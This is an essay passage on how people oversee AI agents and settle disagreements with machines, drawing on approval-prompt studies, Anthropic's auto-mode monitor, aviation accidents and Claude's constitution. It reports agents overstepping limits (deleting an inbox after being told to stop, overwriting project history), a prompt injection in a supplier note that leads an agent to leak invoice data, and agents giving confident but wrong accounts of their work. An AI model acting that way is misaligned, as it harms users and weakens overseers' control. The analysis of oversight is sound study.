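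People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to approve an action. Some of that gap must arise because plans are more debatable than routine commands.

### Setting limits

The officer decides that the agent may read any invoice and edit the supplier list, but may not pay anyone or send email without her approval. Writing these limits in her request may not be enough, because a model can fail to follow instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Separate software can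 block a forbidden action whatever the model does.

Yan tested whether people can set such limits in advance. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second group left those decisions to a model. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

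The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who reviewed every action, and 14.5 points fewer than the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

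Rules can still be useful, but an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. If the officer is certain that raw invoices must never leave the hospital, a "never" rule lets her settle the matter while she is thinking about it, whereas an "ask" rule may leave her to decide in the gap between two meetings.

### Which actions should wait

An agent can open an invoice without approval because doing so changes nothing. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page never needs approval, while uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so a separate language model decides whether to ask the user. Study participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

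An agent may rarely need to wait for human approval if only irreversible actions require it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would wait four times.

An action that looks harmless by itself can complete a harmful sequence. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send this file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file would still break the user's instructions, but this is clear only from the file's history.

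In a study of what an approval prompt should display, 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
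| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last prompt quoted the user's original restriction and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This prompt's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, but this also roughly doubled the time they took, which is acceptable for four decisions but not for hundreds.

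### Interrupting the agent

Halfway through the job, the officer learns that a supplier has changed its bank account. She needs to tell the agent before it prepares the payments. In Magentic-UI, she could pause the work, edit the remaining steps or take over the agent's web browser, and then let the agent continue.

Stopping an agent is easier than redirecting it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One said they had to stop an agent, rewrite the request and start again after a correction failed to get it back on track. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of sessions with real users, and in 40% the agent failed to keep track of the situation. Those agents ran on models from 2024, so current ones may do better. Systematic tests are recent. *When Users Change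 Their Mind* (2026) introduced InterruptBench, the first benchmark of how agents handle interruptions during long tasks on the web.

The agent can also stop on its own. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. An agent that weighed the value of asking would behave in roughly this way, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

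### Reporting what happened

When the officer returns after lunch, the agent could usefully report, "I matched 1,180 of 1,204 invoices. The other 24 have no payment, and for 9 of those I guessed the supplier from part of its name. I haven't paid anyone." She can then check the nine guesses without rereading everything.

Magentic-UI displays a progress bar and collapses the details and screenshots of each finished step. Some participants found it easy to pick up a task again from these summaries, while others struggled to work out what the agent had done. They also differed in how they checked its work. One participant reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agent wasn't taking aquarium prices from the official website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

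The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Instead of fully reviewing the work afterwards, many relied on the agent's plan or on whether its code passed the tests. Both save time, but a plan describes what the agent was supposed to do, and tests cover only the problems someone thought to test for. The agent's explanations aren't a reliable substitute. One developer said they were wrong about 10% of the time and always sounded confident.

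It is safer to base the report on a record that the agent can't write or edit. Hossain and colleagues built a system that logs the commands the agent actually runs and traces which files it used to make each new file. In tests, the system detected 89% of 120 violations, so a report based on its log could still miss some.

### Undoing mistakes

Suppose the report shows that the agent merged two suppliers it should have kept apart. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's memory, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which software can only partly reverse. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both to a saved checkpoint but keeps what the agent learned from the failed attempt. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of the agent's actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them, according to *POLAR* (2026).

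*Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. The officer could restore the supplier list exactly from a copy. If the agent paid the wrong company, she could ask for a refund, which is compensation. She could not undo an email that the auditor had already read.

Even a list with a saved copy may be hard to restore. If a colleague has added ten suppliers since the agent's mistake, restoring the copy would delete them. *Can You Undo It?* therefore requires that, before an agent may act without approval, the system has the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way of doing so and protection for later work.

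People need to be able to roll back an agent's changes, but few systems meet this basic requirement. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to do so. None reported how often recovery succeeded.

### Why people approve the harmful request

If the agent asks about everything, the officer may stop reading its requests carefully, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent makes 200 requests in a day and one is harmful. If the officer approves them all without reading, she is right 99.5% of the time. Reading each one for ten seconds takes 33 minutes and can change only one decision. In this example, she might catch 80% of harmful requests when fresh but only 20% by the afternoon.

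Now suppose a filter shows her only ten of the 200 requests and includes the harmful one 90% of the time. With so few to read, she still catches the harmful request 80% of the time when it is shown. Her chance of stopping the harmful action is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, compared with 20% without the filter. But if she would have stayed careful through all 200 requests, the filter lowers her chance from 80% to 72%.

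Anthropic has evidence that most people don't stay careful when reviewing an agent's requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but this doesn't explain why the rejection rate fell as sessions went on.

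Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the action's effects clear. Developers should also be careful about letting agents learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so the clicks don't prove that they want the agent to skip the question next time.

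### Comparing the remedies

People are more likely to object when they review a plan than when they review every action. But when the officer reviews the plan, she can't catch problems that arise later, such as the hidden instructions in the supplier's note, so she needs at least one more checkpoint before the email goes out.

With batching, the agent finishes a set of related changes before it asks for a review. The officer could compare all the supplier merges side by side and spot an odd one more easily. The agent would have to prepare a whole batch of payments without sending any. Long batches bring back the original problem, because a reviewer can miss a bad change among many good ones. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each fix, since the agent might have changed something else.

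In Anthropic's "auto mode", a separate model reviews the agent's actions, blocking risky ones and letting the rest go ahead. This became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision back to the user.

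In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, so also asking the testers would have stopped almost no additional ones.

Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones. An earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions at Anthropic but missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In those misses, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, and describes auto mode as arguably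 a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

Easy undo is the only one of these remedies that still helps after everyone has missed a mistake. It works well for files but badly for money, messages and private data. So the officer might review the plan, check the supplier merges as one batch with an undo option, and personally approve the payments and the email after seeing their consequences spelled out.

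### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Better approval prompts may not be enough if the person's ability to judge them is declining. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. People can't follow everything an agent produces, so they take shortcuts and approve out of habit. They also do less of the work themselves, so when a rare failure occurs, they are out of practice and don't know the state of the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

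Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on people's approval could create a feedback loop, even if nobody intends it. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training may produce more such summaries, which makes careful review even less likely.

The evidence for this argument is uneven. Attention declined during Anthropic's sessions, which supports the claim about fatigue. Dhanorkar and colleagues illustrate lost familiarity with a developer who struggled to change even a font size in code an agent had written. But much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from studies of other activities, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential".

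Proposals for developers include having users record their own view before they see the agent's, and asking them at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. Agents should ask people only about decisions that need human judgment, and software should check the rest. Developers could also test whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired.

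Employers would have to change how people work. The hospital could have the officer reconcile one month's invoices by hand each quarter to maintain her skill. It could also rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and plant errors to see whether anyone catches them. The person who approves payments should not benefit from approving them quickly or have a target for how many to process.

Much of this monitoring works even when a tired reviewer doesn't notice that her judgment is slipping, which is an advantage over any prompt. But it takes time away from the work the agent was supposed to speed up. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against reviewers in performance evaluations.

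### The case for selective interruption

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something needs attention rather than approving each step. It argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

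The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to provide technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught a dangerous action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who found the agent hard to supervise may have quit long before their 750th session.

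The developers interviewed in Dhanorkar's study rarely watched their agents closely, which is further reason to doubt that experienced users do. But they had mostly given their agents small tasks that they could check afterwards, and software is easier to test than legal advice or a medical decision. Rarely watching an agent is therefore reasonable in programming but could be dangerous in other fields.

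Anthropic has the better case against approving every step, and Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. It is harder to know whether experienced users who interrupt selectively can still recognize a serious mistake after a year of letting the agent work. Counting interruptions can't settle this. Researchers would have to plant harmful actions in these users' ordinary work, compare how many they stop with how many are stopped by people who approve every step, and repeat the test over several months.

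## Who decides when they still disagree

Suppose nobody can find an old X-ray of the man in the emergency department. His memory of a scar raises the model's estimate of a clot from 60% to 65%, still below the 70% at which the hospital starts a blood thinner before the scan. The doctor puts the probability at 85%. The scanner won't be free for two hours, and neither the doctor nor the model has any more evidence.

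Somebody needs final authority. If the person always decides, the doctor orders the drug and the hospital records the disagreement. The hospital could instead agree beforehand that the model's output is final in certain conditions. For example, the pharmacy software could block the drug whenever the estimate is below 70%. Or a third party, such as the senior doctor on call, could decide.

### What each rule can gain

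In the earlier example, the doctor and the model agree on 60 of 100 diagnoses, all correct, and each is right on 20 of the other 40. If either one always makes the final decision, 80 patients get the right diagnosis.

Letting the model decide under agreed conditions gets more cases right if those conditions cover disputes in which the model is usually right. Suppose ten of the 40 disputes concern faint shadows behind the heart, and the model is right about nine of them. The doctor decides the other 30 and is right about 19. The total rises to 60 + 9 + 19 = 88. The hospital needs a record of past disputes to find such conditions, and poorly chosen conditions can bring the total below 80.

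A senior doctor who judged four in five disputes correctly would bring the total to 60 + 32 = 92. That rate is optimistic, because disputes tend to concern hard cases. If she did no better than chance, the total would be back at 80. She also has to examine the evidence herself, preferably before she learns who holds which view. Many European breast screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel decides when they disagree. A second copy of the same model would be a poor third party, because it would probably repeat the first copy's mistakes.

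A third party also takes time, which the hospital has and a pilot may not.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which detects other aircraft from their radio signals without help from the ground. If a collision looks imminent, the two systems coordinate so that one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

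A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning equipment. He noticed the conflict late. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
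| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing crew obeys, but the Tupolev crew descends too |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS commands, repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one pilot had pointed out the command to climb, and another had answered that the controller was guiding them down. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found two immediate causes, which were that the controller failed to notice the conflict in time and that the Tupolev crew kept following his instruction after TCAS had advised them to climb. The BFU also criticized the rules on TCAS,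 which were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed only the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. With only the controller's instructions, the Boeing would have stayed level and passed well above the Tupolev, which had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision. They collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. When several people have to act together, agreeing on which adviser to follow can matter more than picking the better one.

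In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the command. They tell the controller what they are doing, and the controller then stops giving them instructions that would change their path until they report that the conflict is over.

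Pilots don't always follow the rule. *Final Report no. 2165* of the Swiss Accident Investigation Board describes how a controller's mistake brought a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet into conflict near Fribourg in 2011. One crew began to follow TCAS but then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart, with only 50 feet between their altitudes.

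### The last second and the single sensor

TCAS gives commands but usually leaves the flying to the pilots, while the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes the controls itself. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb, then hands control back.

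The designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Acting late serves the second aim, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can also cancel the maneuver with a switch. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his jet dived toward the ground. The system recovered it while his instructor was still shouting over the radio for him to pull up. Under a rule that the person always decides, he would have died, because he was unconscious and couldn't act.

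Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that also moved the controls without the pilots' approval. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor it was using gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

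| System | Time available | Evidence | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Less than a minute | Signals from the other aircraft, independent of the controller | The pilot can refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Seconds at most | The jet's position and motion, compared with a terrain map | The pilot can cancel it with a switch |
| Original MCAS | Seconds, over and over | One sensor | Switches that cut the electric trim, leaving pilots to turn a wheel by hand |

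Time pressure is a reason to decide in advance who has authority, but it does not show whether that should be the person or the machine, since the MAX pilots also had only seconds and MCAS was wrong.

Independent sensors help to settle whether the person or the machine should have the final say. At Überlingen, it should have been TCAS, partly because it measured the other aircraft's position directly, while the controller had been watching another screen. MCAS had no such advantage over the pilots, who could feel the nose drop and read other instruments. Comparing the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed the fault, but not which sensor was wrong. A disagreement between two sensors is enough reason to switch a system off, but keeping it running safely requires a third sensor to show which one is faulty.

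An override limits the damage from problems the designers didn't foresee, but only if people can use it in an emergency. Before the first crash, Boeing's manuals didn't tell pilots that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the trim, as Boeing had by then advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, shuts MCAS off when they disagree, and limits how hard it can push, so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling back.

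Compared with these cases, the hospital's argument for letting software block the blood thinner is weak. Two hours is long enough to call the senior doctor. The model's estimate also uses the same record and X-ray the doctor has already considered, and the model can't examine the patient's leg. An infusion pump that stops itself when it detects air in the line is much more like the F-16 case. The danger is immediate, the pump has its own sensor, and a nurse can clear the line and restart it.

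### Challenging in steps

The Tupolev pilot who noticed the command to climb was right, but his remark changed nothing. Airlines had known about this problem for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crews had made mistakes, and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge an error properly in 31 of them.

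Airlines therefore train crews to voice a concern early and make it harder to ignore each time they repeat it. One scheme, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A copilot who thinks the captain is descending too early might first ask what altitude they are cleared to. If that has no effect, the copilot states the danger, then tells the captain to level off, and finally takes the controls. Many airlines also have a two-challenge rule, under which a pilot who doesn't respond to two challenges counts as incapacitated and the other takes over. With this rule, the copilot doesn't have to decide during an emergency whether taking over is justified.

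A diagnostic model could follow the same steps, except the last. It might ask the doctor whether she has seen that the estimate is below the threshold. It could then warn that the drug could cause serious bleeding in a patient who has no clot. Next it could propose a specific step, such as an ultrasound of the leg, which doesn't need the scanner. Only repeating the warning more forcefully would give her no new reason to change her mind. If she still goes ahead, the model should alert the senior doctor rather than block the order. The hospital would have to decide in advance which disputes are serious enough for an alert, or the senior doctor will soon stop answering.

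### What Anthropic asks of Claude

A general AI model encounters more kinds of disagreement than anyone could list in a manual. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to handle them. Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training.

In ordinary work, the person mostly decides. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It can decline to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, like a "conscientious objector", but it must do so openly, without lying, sabotaging the work or secretly making less than a full effort. On timing, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should refuse a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through.

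A different rule applies when someone with the proper authority wants to halt an action, or to pause or retrain the model. Claude may argue against the decision but must not try to prevent it by illegitimate means. The final say belongs to Anthropic's official decision processes rather than to any individual user or employee. Claude would not owe this cooperation to thieves who stole the model or to a faction inside the company that bypassed those processes.

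Together these rules let Claude refuse to act and let people stop it from acting, so an unresolved disagreement usually ends with nothing happening. Doing nothing is a sensible default when an agent is about to delete a database, but it would not have saved the student pilot.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to accept oversight even when it is confident that it is right, because training is imperfect. It may leave models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". A model with subtly bad values would find its own arguments convincing, so its certainty is weak evidence that it is right. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot that is sure enough of its goal goes ahead.

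Their argument compares four cases.

| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose very little | Things may go well, but by luck |
| Bad values | People can avert a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

A little arithmetic shows how far this reaches. Let p be the probability that the model's values are good, c the loss when people wrongly stop a good model, and L the loss they avert by stopping a bad one. Accepting oversight is better on average if

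(1 − p) × L > p × c

If L is 100 times c, that holds until p exceeds about 99%. So people can trust a model a great deal and still want to be able to stop it. The argument weakens if the people in control are dangerous, because stopping a good model could then do enormous harm. Askell and colleagues concede that a fully obedient AI is only as good as whoever commands it, so they leave Claude free to refuse.

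### Too obedient, or not obedient enough

A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, reports that several acquaintances favor training a model simply to follow orders, which they take to be OpenAI's approach. Anthropic gives its models long-term goals, and a model that cares about the greater good may have more of a motive to subvert human control for its sake than a model that cares only about its current instructions.

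That is an advantage, but an obedient model would also help with a coup if the person it obeys ordered it to. Askell and colleagues want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Whether someone prefers an obedient model depends largely on whether they fear the model's values or its owner's more.

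From the other side, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025), before the constitution appeared, that nobody should build persons who reliably put others' interests first. In his view, if an AI system deserved the moral standing of a human, making it content to serve would not excuse designing it that way. The argument depends on AI systems having that standing, and Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. Askell and colleagues accept that they may be imposing controls they would regret if they could verify that Claude was trustworthy. They also acknowledge an unattractive consequence of their rules, which is that Claude should not undermine legitimate oversight even to stop somebody else's bioweapons attack.

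Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the compromise can last. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, he argues that one AI cannot both do as it is told and do the right thing whenever the two conflict, although it can serve one master while another holds a veto. He worries more about Anthropic's plan to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows than about Claude's obedience now. He thinks an AI that didn't deserve more autonomy would be able to persuade people that it did. If he is right, people should base such decisions on tests and track records that the AI can't influence, and give little weight to its arguments.

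### When obeying makes the result worse

One problem for all these arguments for human control is that once a machine is more accurate than the people overseeing it, their overrides can make the final decision less accurate. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, models a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot. The person tends to order what they prefer but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot can either carry out each order or use all the orders so far to work out what the person wants, and act on that. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person makes mistakes and the robot has the right model of the person, a robot that works out what the person wants can always do better than one that carries out each order.

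Suppose a traveler always prefers an aisle seat but clicks the wrong option 20% of the time. An obedient booking agent gets the seat right 80% of the time. An agent that follows the traveler's majority choice across nine bookings identifies the preference correctly 98% of the time, because it can disobey a mistaken click.

Suppose the traveler orders a window seat because she wants to photograph the Alps. If the agent's model can't represent this reason, it will treat the order as another slip and book the aisle. This is a broken-leg case, and the agent's long record of her choices makes it more confident in its mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can do worse than an obedient one, while a model with unnecessary extra features does less harm. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side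 of obedience.

They also looked for signs that a robot's model is wrong. One kind of robot they studied picks whichever preferences best explain the orders so far. With a correct model, it should always obey the first order, because some set of preferences will explain any single order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something.

The knee MRI study shows that the objection applies in practice, since the radiologists' overrides lost them 36 correct answers in 1,548. The dominance trap may make such losses more common as machines improve. Defenders of human authority have three replies, which support different kinds of authority.

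#### Errors nobody has noticed

The machine's accuracy is an average over past cases, and a software update or a new scanner can change it suddenly. People who can override the machine may catch the problem, but rare faults don't justify letting them overrule it case by case. The radiologists lost about 2.3 correct answers per 100 by overriding the machine. Suppose overrides gained 10 per 100 while the machine was faulty. They would then improve accuracy overall only if the machine were faulty more than about 19% of the time.

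A less wasteful protection would be for a hospital to have radiologists read 50 scans a week without seeing the machine's answers, then follow up to find out who was right. If the machine usually gets 40 of the 50 right and suddenly gets 30, the hospital should switch it off and investigate. This requires authority over the system, but having that authority doesn't reduce accuracy on days when nobody exercises it. The possibility of hidden error is a strong argument for that authority and for what Anthropic asks of Claude, but a much weaker argument for letting a person win every dispute over a scan.

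#### Disagreement about values

A machine's accuracy is measured against a particular goal, and people may disagree about what that goal should be. The man in the emergency department might agree with everyone else that a clot was 85% likely and still refuse the blood thinner because his father died of a bleed. A better estimate would not show that he was wrong. The choice of which risk to take is his, and the doctor's job is to make sure he understands it.

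Milli and colleagues avoid this problem because their robot serves only one person, whose fixed preferences it has to learn. But a hospital has patients, doctors and managers who want different things. A machine might predict all their preferences correctly and still have no right to choose between them. This argument holds however accurate the machine becomes, but it applies only to the part of a decision that depends on values, so it doesn't give a radiologist the right to overrule the machine on whether a ligament has torn.

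#### Who takes the blame

The third reply is that somebody must answer for the decision, and a machine can't. That is true, but it doesn't help the patient if the person who answers makes the decision worse. Holding that person responsible can also be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

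In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more than the machine.

Prosecutors and courts have held different people responsible. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four of the controller's colleagues at Skyguide, the air traffic control company, over the working conditions that night. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller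 in 2004, before the verdict.

People and organizations should be responsible for the decisions they control. If the doctor is free to override the model and has time to think, she can fairly answer for her choice. If the hospital has the software block her order, the hospital should answer for that rule, and the manufacturer for any defect it hid. A doctor who has to sign whatever the model decides is held responsible for a decision she doesn't control. Accountability therefore requires an organization to say beforehand who controls which decisions, and to record both the person's judgment and the model's, even if a person doesn't decide every case.

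### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the same argument arose about society as a whole. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters make a version of the accuracy objection, arguing that if an AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep control from it.

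Executives at other companies had spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that acceptance of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." In an earlier lecture, Ball had said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

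Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

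Amodei replied the same day, writing that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do." He thought neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". His view of having AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was "mixed", because this would often save lives but might need limits. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He also accused them of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about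 the slogans.

Castro (2026) noted in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover of society's future. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting, which "speaks for itself".

The two companies' stated positions are therefore close. Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task. The hardest to reconcile with it comes from a 2024 essay, in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, though he suggested that their judgment could derive from human values. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's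 writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable. But he also thinks that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, other than not building them.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". On paper, this goes further than a slogan. Such a limit would restrict what OpenAI can build, so outsiders could eventually check whether the company had kept to it.

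Amodei's line between governing and completing tasks is harder to maintain than either side suggests. In Anthropic's farming trial, the agent's task was only to help with a data analysis, but its preference about what "productivity" should mean for the cooperative determined most of the analysts' choices. If thousands of offices delegate their analyses to the same few models, those models will shape policy even though nobody voted to let them govern. People would keep the formal right to overrule the models, but might find it as hard to use as the Ethiopian pilots found their switches.

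## How people affected by a decision can contest it

When a doctor and an AI model disagree, the hospital's rules determine whose judgment counts, and the patient has no part in the dispute. Applicants are also left out when an office refuses them a loan or benefit with the help of software. These people often know facts that no one else involved knows. Letting them contest decisions protects them and brings in corrections that the staff and the machine would not reach by discussing the case themselves.

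### A refused loan

A woman asks her bank to lend her €8,000 to replace her boiler. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 480, below the bank's minimum of 520, and an employee confirms the refusal a minute later. The score is wrong because the agency has merged her file with that of another woman with the same name and date of birth, who missed two card payments.

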